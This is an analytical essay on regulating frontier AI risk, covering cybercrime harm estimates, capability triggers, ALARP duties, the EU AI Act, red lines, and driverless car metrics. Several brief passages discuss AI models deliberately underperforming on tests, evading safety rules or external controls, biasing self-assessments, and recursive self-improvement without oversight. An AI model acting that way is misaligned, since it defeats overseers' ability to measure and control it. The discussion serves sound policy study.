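For phishing, for example, Anterola and colleagues assume 80 million attempts a year without AI, of which 10% succeed and cost $10,000 each, for a total of $80 billion. They then assume that a model like Mythos Preview, if anyone could use it, would add 20% more attempts, and that 12% of the new ones would succeed, adding $19.2 billion in harm. Across all ten kinds of attack, they estimate the extra harm at $67.9 billion a year.

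The calculation covers less than the formula does, because it applies the higher success rate only to the additional attempts. If the original 80 million phishing attempts also succeeded 12% of the time, the harm would rise by another $16 billion.

Harm also depends on who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues describe this with an exposure figure, the extra harm under a particular form of access as a share of the extra harm under public access. To keep the extra harm to $1 billion a year, exposure would have to fall to 1 ÷ 67.9, or about 1.5%. Because exposure is a share of harm rather than of users, a company could turn away 98.5% of its users and still miss the target if the remaining users included most of the criminals.

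### How much the 1.5% depends on assumptions

Every dollar figure in the calculation is proportional to the baseline. If cybercrime already costs twice as much, the same percentage increase in attacks causes twice the damage, so the permitted exposure halves.

| Yearly cost of cybercrime without AI | Extra harm with public access | Exposure that keeps extra harm to $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $13.6 billion | 7.4% |
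| $500 billion | $67.9 billion | 1.5% |
| $1 trillion | $135.8 billion | 0.74% |

A company that cut exposure to 3% would meet the target under the lowest baseline and miss it under the other two. A regulator couldn't enforce the 1.5% figure without first settling what cybercrime costs, and the available estimates differ by a factor of ten.

The model's hacking ability has much less influence on the result. About 73% of the extra harm comes from simple, high-volume crimes such as phishing and email fraud, and the estimates for those crimes don't use the simulated network attack. For a model that never completed the attack, the extra harm would still be $49.9 billion, and the permitted exposure would be 2.0% instead of 1.5%. The calculation therefore gives little reason to treat the first successful attack as a turning point.

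Anterola and colleagues are open about these weaknesses. They describe the parameters as their own priors, chosen to illustrate the method, and they adjusted the ten baseline figures until they added up to $500 billion. They used single values instead of the random draws that Murray and colleagues prescribe. They also report two conflicting estimates of how often an AI-assisted attack on a company's network succeeds, 60% from the simulation and 8.4% from multiplying estimates for the separate stages, and do not resolve the conflict.

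The calculation also omits any benefit to defenders. Anterola and colleagues calculated that if defensive uses of AI prevented three-quarters of the simple crimes, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion. Preventing all of them would lower it to about $18 billion.

The comparison with $1 billion is also loose. The figure comes from California's definition of catastrophic risk, which concerns a single incident, whereas the calculation adds up a year of mostly small crimes. Anterola and colleagues use it only as a rough reference point. It would be very strict as a yearly limit, because $1 billion is 0.2% of the assumed cost of cybercrime. Any technology that made online fraud slightly easier could exceed it without causing what most people would call a catastrophe. Koessler and colleagues note that regulators more often set several limits for accidents of different sizes than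 a single limit on the average, and such limits would avoid this problem.

Anterola and colleagues make a firm claim only about public access, where expected harm exceeds $1 billion under every baseline in the table. This conclusion is fairly robust, since at the central baseline it would fail only if they had overestimated the increase in attacks by a factor of 68.

The result for access restricted to vetted customers is much weaker. The estimated extra harm of $0.32 billion a year would meet the target, but it assumes that vetting blocks 99.9% of the harm from the least skilled attackers. If vetting blocked 95%, that group alone would cause about $1.3 billion. The calculation is more useful for deciding what an auditor should measure, such as how often criminals pass identity checks, than for judging whether a company is safe enough.

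### A trigger that one success can set off

Anterola and colleagues also propose a series of triggers for extra safeguards, and they base the lowest one on the simulated network attack. The attack has 32 steps, and no model released before 2026 had completed all of them. The trigger applies when a model's completion rate is "distinguishable from zero". The tester fixes the number of attempts in advance and gives the model a budget of 100 million tokens, the units of text it reads and writes. Fixing the budget is sensible because models complete more steps when they have more tokens.

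The rule applies to a confidence bound, so that "a single noisy draw" does not decide the result. The bound comes from the Clopper–Pearson method, which calculates an exact range for a success rate. For 2 successes in 10 attempts, the range is about 3% to 56%. The trigger applies if the lower end of the range is above zero.

This doesn't solve the problem. The lower end is zero if there are no successes and above zero if there is at least one, however many attempts the tester makes. With one success in *n* attempts, the lower end of the 95% range is:

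1 − 0.975<sup>1/*n*</sup>

The bound is 0.25% for 10 attempts and 0.0025% for 1,000. Both are above zero, so the rule amounts to "at least one success", and the bound has no effect.

A single success shows that a model can complete the attack. But if the model succeeds only occasionally, the verdict depends on luck. If the true success rate is 5%, a test of 10 attempts has a 40% chance of producing at least one success, so two identical models could easily get different verdicts. More attempts would make the trigger more sensitive, so the number of attempts, *n*, sets the real standard.

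A lower bound would make a difference if the rule compared it with a number above zero. If it had to exceed 5%, for instance, a model would need at least 3 successes in 10 attempts, so Mythos Preview would meet the condition and GPT-5.5 would not. Anterola and colleagues chose zero because they would have to defend any other number. They also say the trigger would stand even if their dollar estimates of harm changed. Their most concrete proposal for cyber risk is therefore a capability threshold that they did not derive from expected harm.

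### Why the method gave no number for biological weapons

Anterola and colleagues tried the same approach for biological weapons and concluded that they couldn't justify a number. In cybercrime, analysts can check their estimates against records of attacks, successes and losses. Sophisticated biological attacks are too rare to provide a useful record. Experts can estimate a hypothetical group's chance of success, but no data exist to check their estimates.

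No suitable test exists, either. Anterola and colleagues wanted one that covers every stage of an attack, that other researchers have validated, and that the best models can't already pass, but none met all three conditions. A 2024 RAND study found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without language models, but it scored whole plans rather than separate stages. Anthropic's trials measured how much its models improved people's written protocols. The improvement rose from 1.82 times with one model to 1.97 times with a later one, just below the company's warning level of 2. These trials were small and had no confidence intervals, so the difference may be due to chance.

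The structure of the risk model is also disputed. Anterola and colleagues multiply the probabilities of success at each stage, so a stage with a 1% chance of success keeps the overall chance at or below 1%. This partly reassures them, because AI currently helps most with information, while the hardest stages require materials and practical laboratory skill. But a hard stage offers less protection when an attacker has more than one way through it. If two independent routes each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 19%. Automated laboratories may also make practical skill less important.

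One possible future trigger would require experts to conclude that AI had at least doubled the chance of a successful attack, mainly by helping with the hardest stages. The requirement about the hardest stages doesn't follow from the proposal's own formula. The formula multiplies the probabilities of success at each stage, so doubling any one of them doubles expected harm, whether the stage was easy or hard.

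### Measuring the pace of AI research instead

Anterola and colleagues did not use expected harm for AI that automates AI research, because nothing comparable has happened before and faster progress could worsen many dangers at once rather than lead to one specific kind of harm. Instead, they looked for a standard that leading companies had already accepted in some form.

Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the normal rate of progress, which Anterola and colleagues take to last a year. OpenAI's is progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months. If "several" means three, both thresholds amount to 12 months of progress beyond the trend. Anterola and colleagues adopted the second version, five times the trend for at least three months.

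The Epoch Capabilities Index measures progress by combining scores from many tests. On Anthropic's version, Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026, and a model released 134 days earlier scored 145. That is a gain of 43.6 points a year, 2.7 times the rate of 16.4 for an earlier pair of Anthropic models. This is well below a factor of 5, but if the pace had continued for a year, it would have exceeded the doubling in Anthropic's own threshold.

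This trigger is easy to check, but it can't show that AI caused the acceleration, which might come from more computing power. It also applies only after progress has sped up. Anterola and colleagues reply that unusually rapid progress justifies more caution whatever its cause. That is a reasonable argument for a warning signal, but it doesn't establish how much harm the signal indicates.

### Scenario models and Bayesian networks

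Murray and colleagues' method follows an attack from start to finish. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, recommends Bayesian networks instead. A Bayesian network is a diagram of factors joined by arrows, with a table for each factor that gives its probability for every combination of the factors that influence it. Analysts can include defences as well as attacks and update the whole network with new evidence.

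The main advantage of a network is that it can represent steps that tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has three steps, and that an AI model is equally likely to be strong or weak at hacking. A strong model succeeds at each step 90% of the time, and a weak one 10% of the time. Each step then succeeds half the time on average, so an analyst who treated the steps as independent would calculate a 12.5% chance of completing all three. The actual chance is 36.5%, because a model that succeeds at the first step is probably strong and will probably succeed at the others. If a test then raised the probability that the model was strong from 50% to 90%, the network would raise the chance of a complete attack to about 66%.

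AI abilities tend to rise together. A model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Yet most current risk models assume that their parameters are independent, according to Jackson and colleagues' *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which researchers behind both methods wrote together.

Networks also have drawbacks. Their tables grow exponentially with the number of influences, so a factor with ten yes-or-no influences needs 1,024 rows, and experts would have to supply many of the values. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent how attackers and defenders continually respond to each other. Scenario models are easier to follow and show at which step a safeguard would help most, but networks are better for judging whether the overall risk exceeds a limit. The Berkeley paper illustrates its approach with AI-assisted phishing but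 doesn't propose a specific threshold.

### What the experts left unresolved

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, published in September 2026, draws on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They broadly agreed that several imperfect models would be more useful than a single official one, as in climate science. But they had no settled way to combine models that give conflicting results, or to decide which type of model suits which risk.

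Participants also disagreed about how much detail a model needs. More detail can capture more of an attack, but each extra parameter needs evidence and may interact with all the others. Going from five parameters to ten raises the number of possible pairwise interactions from 10 to 45. Several doubted that the available data could support such complexity and warned that it might create a false sense of accuracy.

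A more basic difficulty for regulation is that risk models can cover only the scenarios someone has thought of. If they omit some routes to harm, their estimate of the total will be too low. A low estimate can still help a company identify its largest known risks, but a legal limit needs an upper estimate. Workshop participants suggested that many current methods may provide only a lower estimate.

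The experts also did not agree on how to validate the models. An insurer can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but the catastrophes in these AI models have not occurred, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Researchers can test parts of a model, for instance with trials comparing novice hackers with and without AI. They can also check whether small changes in the assumptions overturn the result, but neither approach shows that the overall probability is right.

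Qualified experts are scarce, so language models are an attractive source of estimates, and some studies have found that the models' answers correlate closely with those of people. Participants were divided about relying on models. Using AI systems to judge the danger of AI systems would be circular, and a more capable model might give biased answers if it recognised the purpose of the questions.

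Disagreement between risk models matters less for choosing safeguards than for enforcing a limit. Two models may give very different figures for yearly damage but both predict that identity checks would prevent more of it than better filters. A company could act on that shared prediction straight away, but a regulator couldn't use it to decide whether the company had exceeded a $1 billion limit.

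## The case for duties of care and prohibitions instead of numerical targets

When experts disagree about how likely an AI system is to cause harm, a law that depends on their estimates is hard to apply. Opponents of numerical targets prefer rules already used for other dangers. A duty of care requires a developer to reduce risk as far as is reasonable and to document its decisions. A prohibition forbids certain systems or uses, regardless of their benefits.

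### Reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable

British safety law requires companies to keep many industrial risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), traces the meaning of this phrase to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a mine road. The Court of Appeal held that the risk must be weighed against the measures needed to remove it. A company may omit a safeguard only if the money, time or trouble involved would be grossly disproportionate to the gain in safety.

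Suppose a hypothetical AI system for sorting emergency patients causes an average of $1 million worth of harm a year, and an extra check would halve that harm. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify the check only if it cost less than $500,000 a year. If a regulator considers a cost of more than three times the benefit grossly disproportionate, the developer must add the check unless it costs more than $1.5 million a year. In practice the multiple is a matter of judgement, and HSE notes that the courts have given little guidance.

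The duty applies within limits. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with major accident hazards, describes three zones of risk that HSE defined in a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. Risks in the top zone are unacceptable. Risks in the middle zone are tolerable only if the operator has made them as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and risks in the bottom zone are broadly acceptable.

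ALARP therefore can't fully replace limits on risk. The nuclear document, available from ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, says that different industries need different limits, but that all of them need some. But these limits don't have to be numerical. According to the European ALARA Network's *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, the three zones apply whether or not anyone can quantify the risk. This is an advantage for AI, since some of its harms, such as loss of privacy, have no obvious unit.

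### What "acceptable" means in the EU AI Act

Legal scholars have debated whether the EU AI Act contains a similar duty. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act*, criticised the European Commission's original draft, which required developers to reduce risk "as far as possible" and did not mention cost. They considered this unworkable because a developer can always add one more safeguard.

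The evidence comes from medical devices. In 2010, the European Commission objected to a technical standard for treating "as far as possible" as equivalent to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), and the European version of the standard later excluded economic considerations. A group representing the bodies that certify devices reported uncertainty about "where to stop reducing risk", and some consultants advised manufacturers to put their cost calculations in a separate document. Manufacturers could show that they had done everything possible by following the "state of the art", which in practice meant something close to current good practice in the industry. The industry therefore had a large say in how much safety was enough, even though the rule seemed to ignore cost.

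Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred a standard of reasonableness, which courts already apply in negligence cases. Under the common law, a court considers four factors:

- how likely the harm was
- how severe it would be
- what precautions would have cost
- how far those precautions would have reduced the usefulness of the activity

Courts rarely put these factors into a formula. They look for precautions that are obviously out of proportion to the risk, whether too little or too much. The last factor matters for devices that are useful because they are powerful. Turning an electrosurgical unit down below its effective level, for example, would make it less dangerous but also useless for surgery. Under a reasonableness standard, a developer should not release a product if its risk is still too high for its benefit after every feasible precaution.

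Fraser and Bello y Villarino suggested ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") as a compromise between the drafts under negotiation. They thought it suited AI because developers would have to spend relatively more on preventing rare catastrophes, since some risk managers require the cost of a safety measure to exceed its benefit by a wider margin before it can be rejected when the risk is greater.

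The final Act didn't adopt the term. It requires developers to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible", and the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, nevertheless reads the Act as a version of ALARP. He compares its banned practices to the top zone, high-risk systems to the middle and the remaining systems to the bottom. On this reading, the developer of a high-risk system may stop adding safeguards when the cost becomes grossly disproportionate.

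The comparison is helpful, but the text only partly supports it. A safeguard can be technically feasible and ruinously expensive, so any limit on cost must come from elsewhere in the Act, such as its call for an "appropriate balance" in choosing measures. The Act also bans specific practices, such as social scoring by governments, rather than all systems above a certain level of risk.

### Why a flexible standard might suit AI better

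A flexible standard can become stricter without a new law, and Teichmann argues that the duty to follow the state of the art does so. Some bias that no developer knows how to remove may be acceptable now, but it will stop being acceptable once a better method becomes common. A numerical limit would stay the same until someone revised it.

Such a standard can also take account of context. The Principles of European Tort Law, which Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite, make the required care depend on the interest at stake, the danger of the activity, the expertise expected and the cost of alternatives. The same error rate could therefore be reasonable in a tool that a specialist checks but unreasonable in one that the public relies on without expert review.

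A numerical target may also look more objective than it is. At the OECD's 2025 workshop with the UK AI Security Institute, participants warned that "quantification bias" can hide the value judgements behind a probability. They also doubted that regulators could copy the numbers used in aviation and nuclear power, because the most advanced AI systems are new, constantly changing and usable for many purposes, and there are few past incidents to learn from. Some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. This is a fair answer to the point about novelty, but it doesn't address the variety of uses. A reactor has one main purpose, so its engineers can list its important failures more completely than a chatbot's developer can.

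Some standards avoid fixed numbers by comparing a new system with existing ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of GAMAB, a European transport principle that requires a new system to add no more risk than the state of the art. AI developers make similar comparisons but choose different baselines, so their conclusions are hard to compare.

Developers mostly use capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, presents them in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) as a compromise between limits on computing power and limits on risk. Computing power is only a rough proxy for danger, and risk is still hard to estimate. The Forum accepts that capability tests can miss how people will use a system after release, and that risk thresholds could become a more direct basis for decisions once estimates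 are reliable.

The Forum also describes outcome-based thresholds, which Meta has used. A company names an outcome it considers intolerable, works out how someone could use a model to cause it, and tests whether the model would uniquely enable that plan. This ties the test more closely to harm, but the word "uniquely" makes the threshold hard to reach. If two rival models had the same dangerous ability, both could pass because neither would be the only one that enables the plan.

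These companies would have to comply with any numerical target, so they have an interest in arguing that targets are premature. Their point about measurement is still sound, and Koessler and colleagues, who support risk thresholds in principle, hold the same view. But a capability threshold only determines when a developer must add safeguards, so someone still has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

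### The difficulty of testing a duty of care

Supporters of numerical targets object that a duty of care is too hard to test. Another laboratory can repeat a failure-rate test, but no experiment can contradict a developer's claim that it took reasonable care. Fraser and Bello y Villarino acknowledge the related weakness that the companies making these judgements have a financial interest in resolving doubts in their own favour. To counter this, they propose detailed guidance from regulators and a role for the people affected.

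The objection is partly right. An inspector can prove a breach without measuring a failure rate, for instance by finding an inexpensive safeguard that competitors use and the developer left out. But this method identifies only missing precautions, so it won't catch a system that remains dangerous after its developer has taken every precaution known to the industry, the case that worries people most about advanced AI.

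A duty of care may also need the estimates it was supposed to avoid. In the emergency system example, the most the developer had to spend depended on the $500,000 of harm that the check would prevent. If that estimate is out by a factor of ten, so is the spending limit. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) accepts this and uses quantitative risk assessment to decide whether a complex model's benefits justify its risks. A rough judgement is enough when a safeguard is cheap and obviously useful, but when it is expensive and the danger is rare, ALARP depends on much the same uncertain probabilities as a numerical target.

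The problem is greatest for the worst outcomes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers can argue that a system is safe, considers a release with a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The severity appears to be infinite, so even a tiny probability would seem to rule out the release. The paper suggests using ALARP instead, which would let a developer go ahead once further precautions were grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. But if the harm were infinite, no precaution could be disproportionate, so ALARP gives an answer only after someone has placed a finite value on the catastrophe.

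### The argument for red lines

Supporters of prohibition hold that certain risks should not be weighed against cost or excused by low probability. Under ALARP, a developer may stop reducing a tolerable risk once the next safeguard would cost too much, and a limit on expected harm permits a terrible outcome if it is unlikely enough. Jackson and colleagues trace the idea of prohibition to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which treat some risks as categorically intolerable. A country that has joined the landmine treaty can't defend its use of mines by showing that they injure few civilians.

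A regulator can ban an activity without first estimating how likely it is to cause a disaster, and a ban leaves companies less room to argue that their own case is different. One participant in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". The interviewees disagreed about whether red lines would work, and one warned that setting them too early could hold back beneficial development.

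The Global Call for AI Red Lines is a campaign for international bans led by The Future Society, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the campaign's workshops converged on six areas:

- mass manipulation
- children's safety
- loss of control over AI
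- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons

Existing law has different priorities. The mapping study found that the largest body of binding AI prohibitions in its sample falls outside these six areas, though the campaign names mass surveillance as an example of a red line. The international debate is mostly about what models can do, and its proposals would require developers to show before release that a model lacks a specified dangerous ability.

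*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, sets out principles and case studies to help companies and governments define intolerable risk, and treats estimating risk as part of that task. Some of the same researchers later proposed the Bayesian networks for calculating when a cyber threat crosses a threshold. In this line of work, a red line is a limit on measured risk, so it differs less from a numerical target than the comparison with weapons treaties suggests.

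### Microsoft's proposed limits

In December 2026, Microsoft called for new American legislation on AI safety in *AI safety can't wait*, an announcement by its president, Brad Smith. Smith argued that technology was moving faster than society's ability to protect the public. *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he would bar private companies from two uses: AI designed to break encryption, and autonomous recursive self-improvement with unlimited computing power, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors without meaningful human oversight.

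Microsoft's president, Smith, compares AI's most dangerous capabilities to nuclear power (Sataua, 2026, *Microsoft's president compares AI's most dangerous capabilities to nuclear power*). He told CNBC that by 2029 or 2030 the computing power for the most advanced AI might belong in a national laboratory. His comparison suggests restricting ownership more than abolishing the technology, whereas the weapons treaties bind governments themselves.

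The accompanying white paper, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), is more cautious than Smith. Its summary calls for an "evidence-based conversation" about whether to put the most dangerous capabilities off limits. It proposes graduated boundaries for AI that conducts AI research, with safeguards and limits that become stronger as autonomy, capability and risk increase. It also proposes compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. A regulator couldn't apply graduated boundaries without some way to measure how autonomous or capable a system is.

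### What a ban has to measure

Supporters of numerical targets make this point about prohibitions in general. Jackson and colleagues discuss the phrase "meaningful uplift", which companies use for the help a model might give someone making a biological weapon. They agree that the phrase identifies a real concern, but it doesn't specify how much help is meaningful, so two regulators could test the same model and reach opposite conclusions. Smith's second ban has the same problem, because a court would need to know how much computing power counts as unlimited and how much supervision counts as meaningful.

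One researcher interviewed about AI research said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger that people fear. For example, a cap on computing power is fairly precise, but a more efficient method might produce the same dangerous system below the cap. Another researcher expected verification to be "a nightmare".

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is more optimistic about verification. It argues that inspectors should be able to check compliance with any rule on large-scale AI that refers to measurable properties of models, data and code. It also points out that a country trying to cheat would choose the part of the verification system least likely to catch it, so the whole system is only as reliable as that part.

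Even when a ban needs a measurable test, that test doesn't always have to be an estimate of risk. An authority can enforce a ban on social scoring by using documents and witnesses to establish what a system does and who uses it. It doesn't need to know how often the system makes mistakes. An authority can also enforce a limit on computing power without estimating harm, though choosing the limit may require an estimate.

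Testers can't prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Repeated failures at a task show only that the model's success rate is low, not that it is zero, and a more skilled user might get better results. A regulator that bans the ability therefore has to decide what success rate is low enough to count as not having it, which is the same kind of choice as setting an acceptable failure probability. This makes the case for prohibition stronger for uses and activities that an inspector can observe than for abilities that only a test can reveal.

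### Combining guarantees with probabilities

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly from SaferAI, proposes requiring firm guarantees against the worst outcomes and using probabilities for everything else. The proposal is based on a comparison of five industries, each of which combines deterministic and probabilistic analysis. Deterministic analysis gives a yes-or-no answer to whether a system survives a specified accident, however unlikely. Probabilistic analysis covers as many accidents as possible and estimates how likely and how harmful each one is.

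| Industry | Deterministic element | Probabilistic element |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The plant must withstand listed accidents, such as a broken coolant pipe, even if a safety system also fails | Estimates of how often the core could suffer damage or radiation could escape |
| Civil aviation | An aircraft must still climb safely if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off | Ratings of the likelihood and severity of hazards |
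| Cybersecurity | Scores for the severity of known weaknesses, mostly without regard to the likelihood of an attack | Simulations of financial losses |
| Finance | Stress tests of whether banks could withstand a severe recession or market crash | Estimates of the loss that a bank should exceed on, for example, only 5% of days |
| US Navy submarines | Verifiable evidence that the hull will stay watertight and the boat can recover from flooding | Selective use for new technology, such as lithium-ion batteries |

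The submarine programme relies least on probabilities. It excludes probabilistic risk assessments from certification because inspectors can't verify them, and instead requires facts from observations, measurements or tests. Levy and Perl also demand claims that outsiders can check, but they think a certificate should rest on a probability.

The comparison supports mixing methods, though some of the five cases are stronger evidence than others. A severity score for a software weakness doesn't guarantee anything, and a bank that passes a stress test can still fail in a crisis that the test didn't include. Nuclear power and aviation are stronger evidence because their regulators require a design to survive specific failures, even when the estimated probability of those failures is low.

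Touzet and colleagues go further and argue that some harms are so severe that their probability "must be zero". None of the five industries achieves zero risk. A reactor that passes its deterministic tests has shown that it can withstand the accidents those tests cover, but a different accident could still destroy it. A zero-risk rule for AI would be much stricter than the precedents from these industries, and a developer could comply only by not building the system.

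Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that current AI can't provide even the more limited guarantees. General-purpose models behave in too many ways for anyone to list every credible accident. Models can also find ways around safety rules, and some catastrophes, such as a loss of human control, can't be tested directly. Guarantees are also likely to become necessary at about the time risk estimates become less reliable, because very capable models may have abilities beyond what the available tests can measure, or may deliberately underperform on them. They therefore call for urgent research into AI systems that developers can prove are safe.

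Until that research succeeds, regulators could seek firm guarantees about a model's surroundings. Microsoft's white paper recommends limiting each AI agent's permissions to its task, enforcing those limits with controls outside the model, and adding a tested way to pause or shut down high-consequence systems. An inspector could check, for instance, that an agent has no permission to transfer money without predicting how often it would try. This approach is closer to how engineers protect a reactor, but it depends on the controls being secure, and a model that is good at hacking might get past them.

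## Whether safety and trust can be defined so that they can be measured

Limits, duties of care and bans all depend on whether an inspector can tell if a system complies. Words such as "safe" and "trustworthy" don't specify what to count. A definition has to settle six points before two inspectors can apply it and get the same result. The table illustrates these points with invented requirements for a driverless taxi.

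| Point to settle | Example |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Driving without human control |
| Harm | Injuries that need hospital treatment |
| Operating domain | Streets in one city, day and night, except in snow |
| Comparison | Sober human drivers on the same streets |
| Unit | Injuries per million miles |
| Pass mark | No more than half the human rate, with 95% confidence |

Changing any row can change whether a system passes. A driverless taxi might pass in dry weather but fail in rain, or pass when compared with all human drivers but fail when compared with sober ones. A definition can also specify every row and still be poor. China's 90% requirement is easy to apply, but an output that incites people to subvert state power lowers the score no more than one that breaches someone's privacy.

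### The widening meaning of "safety"

Engineers have a fairly settled definition of safety. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, describe it as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, where harm means damage to human health, property or the environment. Testers can count deaths and injuries and measure damage, whatever level of risk is considered unacceptable.

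Fearnley and Habli, of the University of York, argue that the meaning of "safety" has since widened in AI. They borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that words about harm gradually come to cover more. "Bullying" once meant repeated and deliberate aggression among children, but now also covers shunning a colleague at work. "AI safety" has spread to new kinds of harm, such as discrimination, the erosion of democracy and human extinction, and to milder harms, such as anxiety or low mood after using a chatbot.

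A wider definition of safety draws attention to harms that older engineering methods overlooked and pushes developers to specify which harms their safety arguments cover. But it can also make the word too vague to use. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit, John Tasioulas of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI complained that its declaration stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun".

The lack of a common unit for harms is a bigger obstacle to measuring safety than the number of harms. A tester can count injuries and compare how often a hiring system rejects equally qualified men and women, but damage to democracy has no agreed unit, and human extinction has no past frequency. A single safety score would also require judging how bad different harms are relative to each other, such as how many unfair rejections are as bad as one broken leg. A law can avoid this by setting a separate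 test for each named harm, and by relying on duties of care or bans for harms that no one can yet measure. A certificate would then list the harms it covers instead of calling the system safe.

### Which human driver a car should match

Driving looks like an easier case, because the harms are familiar and human drivers provide a comparison. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles under which driverless cars will be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, a standard British law already applies to people. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, explains that this standard is higher than that of the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had also considered requiring cars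 to be safer than the average driver, or as safe as a driver who is never at fault in an accident.

The department decided against a standard above "careful and competent", partly because nobody had defined one in measurable terms. "Careful and competent" is also hard to measure, because accident statistics don't separate careful drivers from careless ones. In workshops for the department, members of the public found the phrase somewhat ambiguous and described careful driving in terms of behaviour rather than accident rates. Britain's driving-test and vehicle-approval agencies have therefore drawn up a list of behaviours to look for in driverless cars.

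An average accident rate is easier to measure, but it can mislead. The engineer Philip Koopman has argued for years that "Safe Enough is not a single number", the wording he used in a 2023 talk, *How safe is safe enough for Autonomous Vehicles*. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, accept that driverless cars should have a lower net risk than human drivers but deny that this is enough. In one of their invented cases, driverless cars halve road deaths, but everyone they harm is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death involves a car that rolled through a stop sign. The average improves in both cases, but it doesn't show who bears the risk or whether the car drove negligently.

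The comparison can also be unfair. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest, the state turnpike. A driverless car that used only the turnpike could be more dangerous than the people who drive there and still have a lower death rate than the state average. Better equipment can have a similar effect. If automatic emergency braking accounts for a driverless car's whole advantage over older vehicles, a person might drive the same new car more safely than the computer does. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy".

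The comparison also depends on which human drivers are used as the baseline. Koopman (2024) puts the share of road deaths linked to alcohol and other impairment at 28%. If impaired drivers cover only a small share of all miles, a self-driving car with a death rate 20% below the human average would still be more dangerous than the average unimpaired driver.

*Better Than Whom?*, in the newsletter Changing Lanes, reports that Koopman prefers to compare driverless cars with a careful and competent driver rather than an average one. He applies this standard to a crash near a school in Santa Monica involving a Waymo driverless taxi. In his view, the car's reaction time is not the main issue, because a careful driver would have slowed down beforehand on seeing the double-parked cars, the crossing guard and the children.

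A regulator could combine these kinds of evidence by comparing injury rates with those of sober drivers on the same roads, setting separate limits for harm to pedestrians and children, and checking for careless manoeuvres. Some of the data already exist. The Department for Transport cites Waymo research that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers over 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025. That distance is too short to show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. Koopman and Widen put the American average at one death per 74 million miles, so human drivers would have caused less than one death, on average, over the same distance.

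### Why a law should not aim for more trust

Trust is an attitude of the person who relies on a system, while trustworthiness is the set of properties that justify this reliance. *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from the British research network RAi UK, makes this distinction and notes that trustworthiness has no universally accepted definition. It also ties trustworthiness to an operating domain, so a system can deserve trust in one setting but not in another.

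Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, offers a way to make trustworthiness testable. He builds on the philosopher Katherine Hawley's view that trusting someone to do something means believing they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. For an AI system, the commitments are documented requirements, such as a level of accuracy in a particular use. Ferrario calls the full set a "trustworthiness profile". A tester can check the profile only if the developer describes the system's purpose precisely, for example as "sorts emergency patients into high and low priority" rather than "supports doctors". Ferrario recommends that documents under the EU AI Act include such precise descriptions.

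A law that aimed to increase trust could make people less safe. A company can win trust without improving its system, for instance by giving a chatbot a confident tone, and users may then miss more of its mistakes. Too little trust also does harm, such as when a doctor ignores a correct warning. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) notes that automation researchers have long studied both excessive reliance and disuse. A better aim for the law is warranted reliance, in which people depend on a system when it is likely to be right and check or reject its output when it isn't.

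### Measuring reliance

A tester can measure appropriate trust by recording how often people accept right outputs and how often they reject wrong ones. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, to three users.

| User | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 of 80 (100%) | 0 of 20 (0%) | 80 |
| Rejects everything | 0 of 80 (0%) | 20 of 20 (100%) | 20 |
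| Checks selectively | 72 of 80 (90%) | 15 of 20 (75%) | 87 |

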